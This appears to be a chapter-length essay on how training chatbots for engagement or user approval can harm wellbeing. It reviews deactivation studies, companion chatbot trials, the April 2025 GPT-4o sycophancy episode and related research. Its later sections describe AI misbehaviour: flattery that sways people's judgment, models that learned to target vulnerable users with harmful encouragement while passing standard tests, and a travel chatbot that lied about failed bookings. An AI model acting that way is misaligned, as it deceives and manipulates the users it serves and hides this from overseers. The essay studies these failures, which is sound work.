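The prices are also for quitting while everyone else stays on the platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then along with the other participating students at their university.

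| Average value to users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to stop alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to stop when the others have been paid to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay to have everyone stop, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

By this measure, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist. The most common reason they give for using it anyway is fear of missing out.

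A little algebra shows how this is possible. Let U be the value of using TikTok when others do, and N the value of not using it when others do, both measured against a world without TikTok. The price for stopping alone is U − N, which averages $55. U averages −$24, so N averages −24 − 55, or −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it and would be $79 worse off as the only one who quits. Bursztyn and colleagues call a product a trap for someone when U − N is positive and U is negative.

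The choices could have had real consequences, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. In the Instagram survey, participants put the chance of that happening at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely were even more eager for everyone to stop. To check whether the students were expressing a general dislike of phones or technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps and found that users wanted those to exist. However, the results come from college students, who may feel more pressure than most people to be where their friends are.

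A product market trap undermines the argument that people's use of a product shows its value to them. Users can choose freely and predict the consequences correctly, and still be worse off than if nobody had built the product. A company can also increase engagement either by making the product better or by making life without it worse. In their 2026 research summary, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues support regulating features that mainly make people worse off when they stay away.

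Companion models are less prone to this kind of trap, because nobody is left out socially by not having a private chatbot. But a chatbot that pleads with a user who says goodbye also makes leaving worse without making the conversation better. A trap could also form more slowly if Dana's friends started taking their own troubles to chatbots. She would then have fewer people to call, and giving up her chatbot alone would leave her worse off than if they all stopped together.

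### From a whole product to a target

None of these experiments directly tests an optimization target. They compare having a product with not having it, while a company choosing what to train on has to compare one version with another. For example, a companion model might raise its users' wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations compared with having no chatbot, while a new version trained on return visits raises it by only 0.04. A deactivation experiment on the new version would find that it benefits people, even though the new training had removed more than half of the original benefit. Conversely, a product that harms people on the whole may have become much less harmful with its latest update. The Facebook results don't show whether the company should have rewarded comments instead of time, or neither.

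Randomly assigning people to the two versions and measuring their wellbeing would answer that question more directly. Adding a third group without the product could reveal whether both versions are worse than nothing, which a two-group comparison would miss.

The results also apply only to people who agree to stop. In 2020, fewer than 1 percent of the users whom Meta invited completed the experiment. The experiment excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to stop, and those may be the people who benefit most from a product or depend on it most.

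These limits matter more for companion models, which none of the three experiments took away. People who stop using ChatGPT for work can ask a colleague instead, but a housebound woman who loses her only company may have no substitute. Someone attached to a chatbot might also grieve for it, and a two-week experiment might mostly measure that grief. Grief would not show that the chatbot had been good for them, just as withdrawal symptoms do not show that cigarettes are good for a smoker. A longer break could help distinguish grief from the loss of a real benefit, but researchers would need to take care before withdrawing a support model from anyone in distress.

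If Dana asked for $500 to give up her chatbot for a month, researchers could not tell from the price alone whether the chatbot was helping her through a hard year or she had become unable to stop using it. A study that capped the asking price at $102 would exclude her from its comparison.

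## Liking and wanting in trials of companion chatbots

Dana's asking price would reflect how much she wants her chatbot, which may differ from how much she enjoys it. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in a thing, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue with it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes as much as ever while enjoying them less. Someone is dependent on a chatbot when their desire for it persists or grows without matching enjoyment or benefit.

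Growing attachment alone does not prove harm. In a good marriage, the early excitement fades while the couple become more attached, and both are better off for it. Smokers get no such benefit from their attachment to cigarettes. To tell which kind of attachment people form to a companion chatbot, researchers have to track liking, wanting and wellbeing in the same people for long enough to see whether the three diverge.

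### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or Oxford, enrolled 2,028 British adults in a four-week trial in 2025. They needed chatbots that were as alike as possible except in how much they behaved like a would-be friend.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in stages before it produces the next word. The team trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers to add to the activations at one of those stages. Using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply, they searched for a vector that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. They then multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it, which gave five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The coldest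 version was formal and impersonal, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and described experiences it could not have had.

Written instructions can produce similar behavior, but a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to act differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

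Each participant kept the same version for the whole month. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (emotional or political), and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations. Participants noticed the memory, but it made little difference to most outcomes. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91 percent stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

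The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. The first six rows are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm chatbots |
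| Sadness at parting | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm chatbots |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked at the start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) | Asked at the start and end |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) | Asked at the start and end |

Participants initially liked the warm chatbots more than the cold ones, but most of that gap closed. Liking for the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while liking for the cold ones rose by 0.19.

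Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. The 6 points in the table are the average gap between the warm and cold groups, not growth over the month. Sadness also grew by about 2 points a week across all groups, but most of that increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Some of the growth may therefore reflect sadness about that loss rather than a desire that had been building for weeks.

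The question about future companionship is less open to that objection. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm chatbot were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, this is good evidence that a companion model can create some of the demand it later satisfies. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

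Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by, and the decline was steeper with the warm chatbots. This makes the results more worrying, because the relationships were not deepening in other ways, as the good marriage did. The warmth did not improve participants' health either. The trial could have detected an average effect on emotional health about as large as that of leaving Facebook, but the margin of error on social health leaves room for a benefit of up to 0.10 standard deviations. Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the improvement shrank over the month.

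Both groups had a chatbot, so these figures can't show whether having one is better than having none. Kirk and colleagues tried to find out by comparing participants in the main trial with people who had only one conversation. Those who had discussed politics for a month ended with better emotional health than the one-conversation group, by about 0.09 standard deviations, while those who had discussed their feelings ended at about the same level as that group. The researchers suggest that daily emotional conversations may take time away from more beneficial activities without being harmful in themselves.

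That interpretation relies on a non-randomized comparison. The two studies recruited separately from the same pool, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation. The same caution applies to the finding that people were twice as likely to spend extra time saying goodbye after a month as after one conversation. The main trial did randomize conversation topics, and emotional conversations left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than political ones.

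The steering also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 percent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of settings, but its warm chatbots were probably more flattering as well as friendlier, and the trial can't separate the effects of flattery and friendliness.

### Dependence in individuals

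The researchers also looked for individuals who came to enjoy their chatbot less but want it more. For each participant, they estimated trends in liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and wanting (how sad they were at parting). Both rose for 45 percent of participants and fell for 18 percent. Another 14 percent came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23 percent came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence.

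To measure how much the warm chatbots contributed, they used a figure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Warm chatbots led to one extra person with the dependence pattern for every 23 exposed, compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics had the same effect. Having both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, the combination that comes closest to the way people use companion models, led to one extra case for every 11 people compared with having neither, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

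The 23 percent includes anyone whose trends in liking and wanting went in opposite directions, however slightly, so it does not estimate how many people had a problem. The trend in wanting also depends on four answers to a single question, the last given just before the chatbot disappeared. The differences between groups are more trustworthy than the overall share because everyone faced the same ending. The evidence for warmth alone is still modest. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test for an increase, and would be about 0.05 in the usual two-sided test. The evidence for the combination is much firmer, with a p-value of 0.002.

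### Why first impressions mislead training

Participants found the chatbot most engaging at the moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and less so at 1. Their attachment and interest in future companionship also peaked at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the theory that people are uneasy with robots that look almost human. On this account, a chatbot that gushes or claims to have had a childhood goes further than people will accept from a machine. The trial did not test this explanation, though a preliminary study made it unlikely that the warmest version was simply less coherent.

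Training on users' ratings would push a model toward the peak from either side. A company that did this would end up with a moderately warm chatbot, because users would mark down an overbearing one. Moderately warm chatbots are also the kind that users find hardest to leave. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of 0.28, already more than halfway from neutral to the peak.

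Companies usually collect those ratings from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. A reward model trained on first conversations would add 11 points for warmth, although by the twentieth conversation it is worth only 4. Suppose the warm version also makes more factual mistakes, which lower its user ratings by 6 points. It would rate 5 points higher than the other version in a test of first conversations but 2 points lower after a month, so a company relying on that test would ship the version its regular users like less.

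Ratings of helpfulness were a steadier guide to the choice between warm and cold. Participants saw no difference between them on average, and that did not change over the month. But helpfulness ratings were not stable in every comparison. People who discussed their feelings found the chatbot less and less helpful relative to those who discussed politics, while the gap in how much they relied on it grew from 7 points to 10. (Reliance here covered wishing to talk to the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it had told them.)

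Asking people to rate a model only after their twentieth conversation would remove most of the novelty, but the ratings still would not measure benefit. At the end of the month, the warm chatbots were still 4 points more engaging, and their users' emotional health was no better.

### Does a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared chatbots with one another. Other experiments have compared a chatbot with a person, with apparently conflicting results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a companion chatbot worked as well as a human conversation partner. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) found that only the human helped. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and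 OpenAI, instead compared different ways of using ChatGPT, following 981 adults for four weeks.

| Trial | Comparison | When people reported loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | A person, YouTube videos or doing nothing | Before and after one session | Chatbot helped as much as a person and more than YouTube |
| De Freitas and colleagues | A control condition | Over seven days | Chatbot reduced loneliness throughout the week |
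| Li and colleagues | A fellow student or a one-sentence journal | Before and after two weeks | Only the fellow student helped |
| Fang and colleagues | Other modes and topics of conversation | Before and after four weeks | Slight fall across all groups |

The timing of the questions explains much of the conflict. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just before and just after a conversation. A chatbot can make someone feel less lonely in the moment without changing how lonely their life is. The relief did recur over a week, so it was not only due to the novelty of a first conversation. In a further experiment, it depended more on whether the chatbot made people feel heard than on how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so a company that relied on their expectations would undervalue it.

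Li and colleagues asked 296 new university students about their loneliness at the start of the study and again after two weeks. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen first-year student, another talked to a chatbot called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted a peer and by about 2 percent among those who talked to Sam. It also fell by about 2 percent in the journal group.

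Sam did ease negative mood more than the journal. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), an account from Li's university, the University of British Columbia, reports that Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to respond with empathy when talking to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else, which a chatbot does not let them do, though the trial did not test this explanation directly. It fits Lott and Hasselberger's argument that a chatbot can't be a friend.

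The comparison groups also differed. In the one-session experiment, participants in the human condition chatted once with a stranger. In the student trial, they texted the same peer for two weeks, someone whose life was similar to theirs, so a friendship could develop. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a paper on the psychology of these bonds, points out that the student pairs had also met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Memory is probably not the main reason for the result, since it made little difference in the British trial.

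With about 100 students in each group, the trial would probably have missed a benefit of less than about 0.3 standard deviations for the chatbot over the journal. Its evidence that a peer helps more than a chatbot is therefore stronger than its evidence that the chatbot does nothing.

Afterwards, the students who had texted a peer were the most likely to keep up the habit, followed by the chatbot group and then the journal group. As a measure of benefit, continued use correctly ranks the peer first, but it also ranks the chatbot above the journal, although the two did equally little for loneliness. A company that compared the chatbot only with the journal would mistake the extra use for extra benefit.

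The journal group also helps with interpreting the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. That trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the fall. The students in the journal group, who wrote one sentence a day and used no chatbot, also became slightly less lonely.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Participants had to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes, compared with 4.4 for text. Across the trial, participants who talked longest were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their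 starting levels. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, so other events could have affected both usage and wellbeing. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might both talk more and feel lonelier.

For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The finding that voice reduces dependence is less certain than the finding that it increases use, because adjusting for use undermines the random assignment. The voices themselves made people talk longer, so the adjustment compares different sorts of people. Six minutes a day was typical for people given the engaging voice, but someone who typed for that long was unusually keen.

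People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose their topics. This also seems to conflict with the British trial, where emotional topics increased reliance. Here too, the comparison groups differ. Those with a free choice could bring up their feelings whenever they wanted, while the British control group had to argue about government policy.

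### A year of use

Four weeks is short compared with how long a friendship can last. No randomized trial of companion chatbots has lasted a year, so the evidence on longer use comes from observing people who chose to use them.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Three quarters of the 439 were still using chatbots. People whose daily lives involved the app more at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves, whatever their original reason for using it. Among those who kept using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

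People who used the chatbots more at follow-up had lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. This pattern would be expected if chatbots displaced time with people, but the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. The same pattern could appear if people used chatbots more because their friends had moved away that year. Use at the start also did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the researchers adjusted for use at follow-up.

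The estimated effect on wellbeing through less time with people is also tiny. Using the app one standard deviation more was associated with spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations. The findings are even less certain because the study lost 63 percent of its original participants. Most of them had left the survey platform, but those who returned had been less happy and had used the app less at the start than those who didn't. The analysis corrects for such differences only to the extent that the first survey can predict who returns.

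The experiment in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks is better evidence of displacement, because it was randomized and participants' contact with other people rose. However, few participants used AI for company.

Loneliness probably also drives people to chatbots. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an app company's research summary, Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions. If both effects are real, a lonely person could use a chatbot more, become lonelier, and then use it even more, which a company would see as steadily rising engagement.

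Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, followed people through their Reddit posts instead of surveys. They found 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They matched these people with similar Reddit users who posted about general chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. They then compared how much each group's language had changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed differences between the groups.

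After joining the forums, Replika users wrote more about other people, but their posts also contained more language of grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Replika may have harmed them. But people don't necessarily start posting in a forum when they start using a chatbot, and some may have joined the forums because their lives were already getting worse, which matching on earlier posts can't fully rule out. Some of the grief may also have been about the chatbot. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on research showing that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users and heard that chatbots gave people emotional support and a chance to practice social skills, but also led some to rely on them too much and withdraw from others.

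### What users would otherwise be doing

The studies also recruited different kinds of people. The British participants were a cross-section of adults whom the researchers paid to talk to a chatbot, and only 8 percent had already been using AI every week for company or emotional support. The students were at risk of loneliness but had hundreds of potential friends nearby. The Character.AI and Replika users had sought out a companion themselves, and many had used it for a year or more.

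A chatbot's effect on a person depends on what they would do without it. A new student might otherwise text a classmate, and the chatbot is a poor substitute for that. A housebound woman's alternative on most evenings may be television or nothing, which is closer to the comparison in the one-session experiments, where the chatbot did better. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, similarly suggests in UBC's account that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, but none of these trials tested that.

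A company that trained one model to maximize use by both the student and the housebound woman would value an hour the student would have spent with a friend as much as an hour of the woman's otherwise empty evening.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

Some psychologists doubt that these bonds should be called attachment or addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues found that none of 12 studies established either. In psychology, attachment means that a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws confidence from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Addiction requires that people lose control of a habit, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite real harm. Going to a chatbot for reassurance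 does not meet that standard.

The review is not exhaustive, and the lack of proof in 12 studies does not rule out such bonds. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that attachment theory does fit companion models. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research in which some people had developed addictive patterns of use that affected their daily lives.

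Part of the disagreement is about words. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often used "addiction", "dependence" and "reliance" interchangeably. Almost all the studies were surveys, and more than half had recruited students. Some questionnaires include items from scales for social media or smartphone addiction. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a man who can't sleep without saying goodnight to his companion chatbot might get similar scores. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues propose keeping the word "dependence" for cases of impaired control or harm to daily functioning.

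By that stricter standard, Kirk and colleagues did not demonstrate dependence. They measured sadness at parting and a wish to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which correspond to two of the four marks of attachment. They did not report whether anyone had tried to cut down and failed, or had neglected work or friends. Few participants would have had the chance to develop these problems, because they talked to the chatbot for only five to ten minutes a day.

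A company choosing what to optimize for needs to worry well before use becomes a disorder. In the British trial, warmth increased people's desire for AI companionship without changing their emotional health. A target based on return visits would reward that warmth even if no user met the criteria for addiction.

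## Approval given in the moment

Users show approval by giving a thumbs-up or a heart, or by choosing between two replies. Approval differs from engagement because people can like an answer and have no reason to come back. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to close a dead relative's bank account may give the answer a thumbs-up and never open the app again. Approval also differs from endorsement, which people give later, after reflection. If the chatbot helps Dana write an angry message to her sister, she might love the draft at first and regret sending it a few days later.

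Approval avoids some of the problems that make wellbeing hard to train on. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, whereas a fortnightly questionnaire score covers hundreds. Ratings are also plentiful. Meta's assistant receives one heart per thousand messages, and even at that rate, a service handling 100 million messages a day would collect 100,000 ratings daily. Users can also show dislike through ratings. Usage data often hides it, since a person who sends another message may be delighted or may be repeating a question that the chatbot got wrong. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

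A thumbs-down is most useful when models make obvious mistakes. As models improve, complaints about basic failures become rarer, and more of the feedback comes from other kinds of conversation. Users also dislike some correct replies. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because people rarely react warmly to being refused.

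Training on approval can also produce different faults from training on engagement. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and when Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began closing its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" A company that optimized for time spent would want its model to keep the conversation going.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented failure involving approval is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

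Changes that are harmless separately can together make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the flattering reply scores 1 point lower on the primary reward but 3 points higher on user approval. If approval has a weight of 0.2, the flattering reply loses by 0.4 points. If two changes each add 0.1 to the effective weight of approval, either one alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.1, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2.

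In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH but soon withdrew it.

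OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try each new model said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against the favorable test results and decided to launch the model.

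OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It later acknowledged more serious faults in the model, including fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

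It is unclear why a model that did well in the A/B test annoyed so many people. Flattery may be hard to recognize in a single conversation, because someone who hears that their idea is brilliant has little to compare it with. It becomes obvious when thousands of people post the replies they received online. The loudest critics may also have differed from the average user, whose response the A/B test measured.

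The episode does not prove that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic, which would include the late March version that OpenAI restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, the earlier sycophancy must have had another cause.

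Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI still faced pressure to please users after it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 as the default in August 2025. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still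 used it every day, but Fortune (2026) reported that many of its fans were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold.

### Flattery and quarrels

The GPT-4o episode doesn't show whether flattery harms the people who approve of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using disputes between people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

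The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the poster in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows, in points on scales from 1 to 7, how people who got the sycophantic replies differed from the others.

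| Outcome | Imagined quarrel (two experiments) | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

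People who received sycophantic replies trusted their source more and often described it as objective or fair. In the 2025 preprint of Cheng and colleagues' paper, participants described the sycophantic chatbot this way about as often as the other one. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgment. A friendlier tone did not change that effect either, so in these quarrels, at least, flattery rather than friendliness changed people's minds. Kirk and colleagues could not separate the two in their month-long trial.

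A company could easily detect such a preference. Judging from the margin of error, the 0.46-point gap in quality is about a third of a standard deviation. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting it would take about 150 people per group, whereas detecting an effect on wellbeing as large as that of leaving Facebook would take more than 4,000. Two successive releases would rarely differ as much as these chatbots did, but a company could still tell that users prefer a version long before it could tell whether that version is good for them.

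The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as agreement. According to the preprint, the researchers told one chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of a chatbot that condemned people unfairly. Since nobody had established who was right in those real quarrels, a participant who became less willing to apologize was not necessarily making a mistake. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of bad judgment, because the forum had found the poster at fault in each.

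Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions over a single session, so they could not tell whether anyone went back to the chatbot or lost a friend. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, the study is strong evidence that flattery can raise approval while making people less willing to mend a relationship.

### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in real use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They distinguished three ways a conversation might weaken a person's own judgment. The chatbot might encourage false beliefs, for example by confirming that a user's colleagues are spying on them. It might make value judgments for the user, such as declaring their partner "toxic". Or it might take over personal decisions, for example by writing romantic messages that the user sends word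 for word.

The researchers had a model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without anyone reading them. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort one of the three.

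Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgments against their own values. Some had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me". This drop partly results from the method, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used.

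Users' ratings can't reflect mistakes they haven't noticed. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, and most of them expressed no regret.

These figures do not show that the worrying replies caused the higher ratings. People who ask a chatbot to judge their ex may be more grateful for any answer than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet, although the pattern held across all subject areas. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who give a thumbs up or down are also unusual, since people mostly rate replies that stand out as very good or very bad. Cheng and colleagues' experiments make a causal explanation more plausible, but they tested only flattery.

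Neither study measured wellbeing. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, compared wellbeing with how much people liked the chatbot, using 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 Replika users in a 21-day trial. It classified remarks by the users and the chatbot, then tested which kinds were associated with liking the chatbot and which with changes in wellbeing. Liking the chatbot and wellbeing were not correlated. Users who liked the chatbot more praised it and spoke of it as a closer companion, but they also expressed more distress and dwelt more on negative thoughts. Worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness were associated with a largely different set of distress signals.

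With only 52 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest link. If it measured a correlation of zero, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.27. A correlation across users also can't show what happens when a company changes the model to raise ratings. But the result doesn't support the assumption that the users most satisfied with a companion model are the ones it helps most.

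### What an average rating hides

An older experiment gives a reason to doubt that a company's tests will reveal sycophancy whenever the company looks for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Most gave good ratings when the chatbot offered sound advice, but a minority did so when it encouraged them to go ahead.

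Even when that minority was only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or overdependent, but the chatbot also learned to target them when the descriptions didn't include those traits.

An average can hide a change that affects only a few susceptible users. Suppose training raises the share of thumbs-up from 50 to 90 percent among the 2 percent of users who are susceptible and changes nothing for the rest. The overall share rises from 50 to 50.8 percent, which looks like a small improvement. A wellbeing survey would hardly help, because if each susceptible user lost 10 points on the WHO-5, the average would fall by only 0.2 points. Detecting a drop of that size would take about 157,000 people in each group, assuming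 a standard deviation of 20 points.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to distinguish the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users from the original. Adding ordinary safety training improved test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot booked travel. That chatbot had learned to lie that failed bookings had gone through, and with the filter it learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

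The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful advice. The models were also small by today's standards. But the experiment does show that training on ratings can teach a model to treat users differently without anyone intending it.

Later work has found that harm is concentrated in a minority of real users, but has not clearly shown that ratings taught a deployed model to target them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations were more likely to threaten a user's judgment when the user seemed vulnerable. Targeting could explain this, but a chatbot that agreed with everyone would produce the same pattern if vulnerable people brought it more dangerous ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. After the release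 of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT may not have caused those signs, but a group that small could be seriously harmed without visibly changing an average rating. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, says only that training on human feedback "may reward models for manipulating users".

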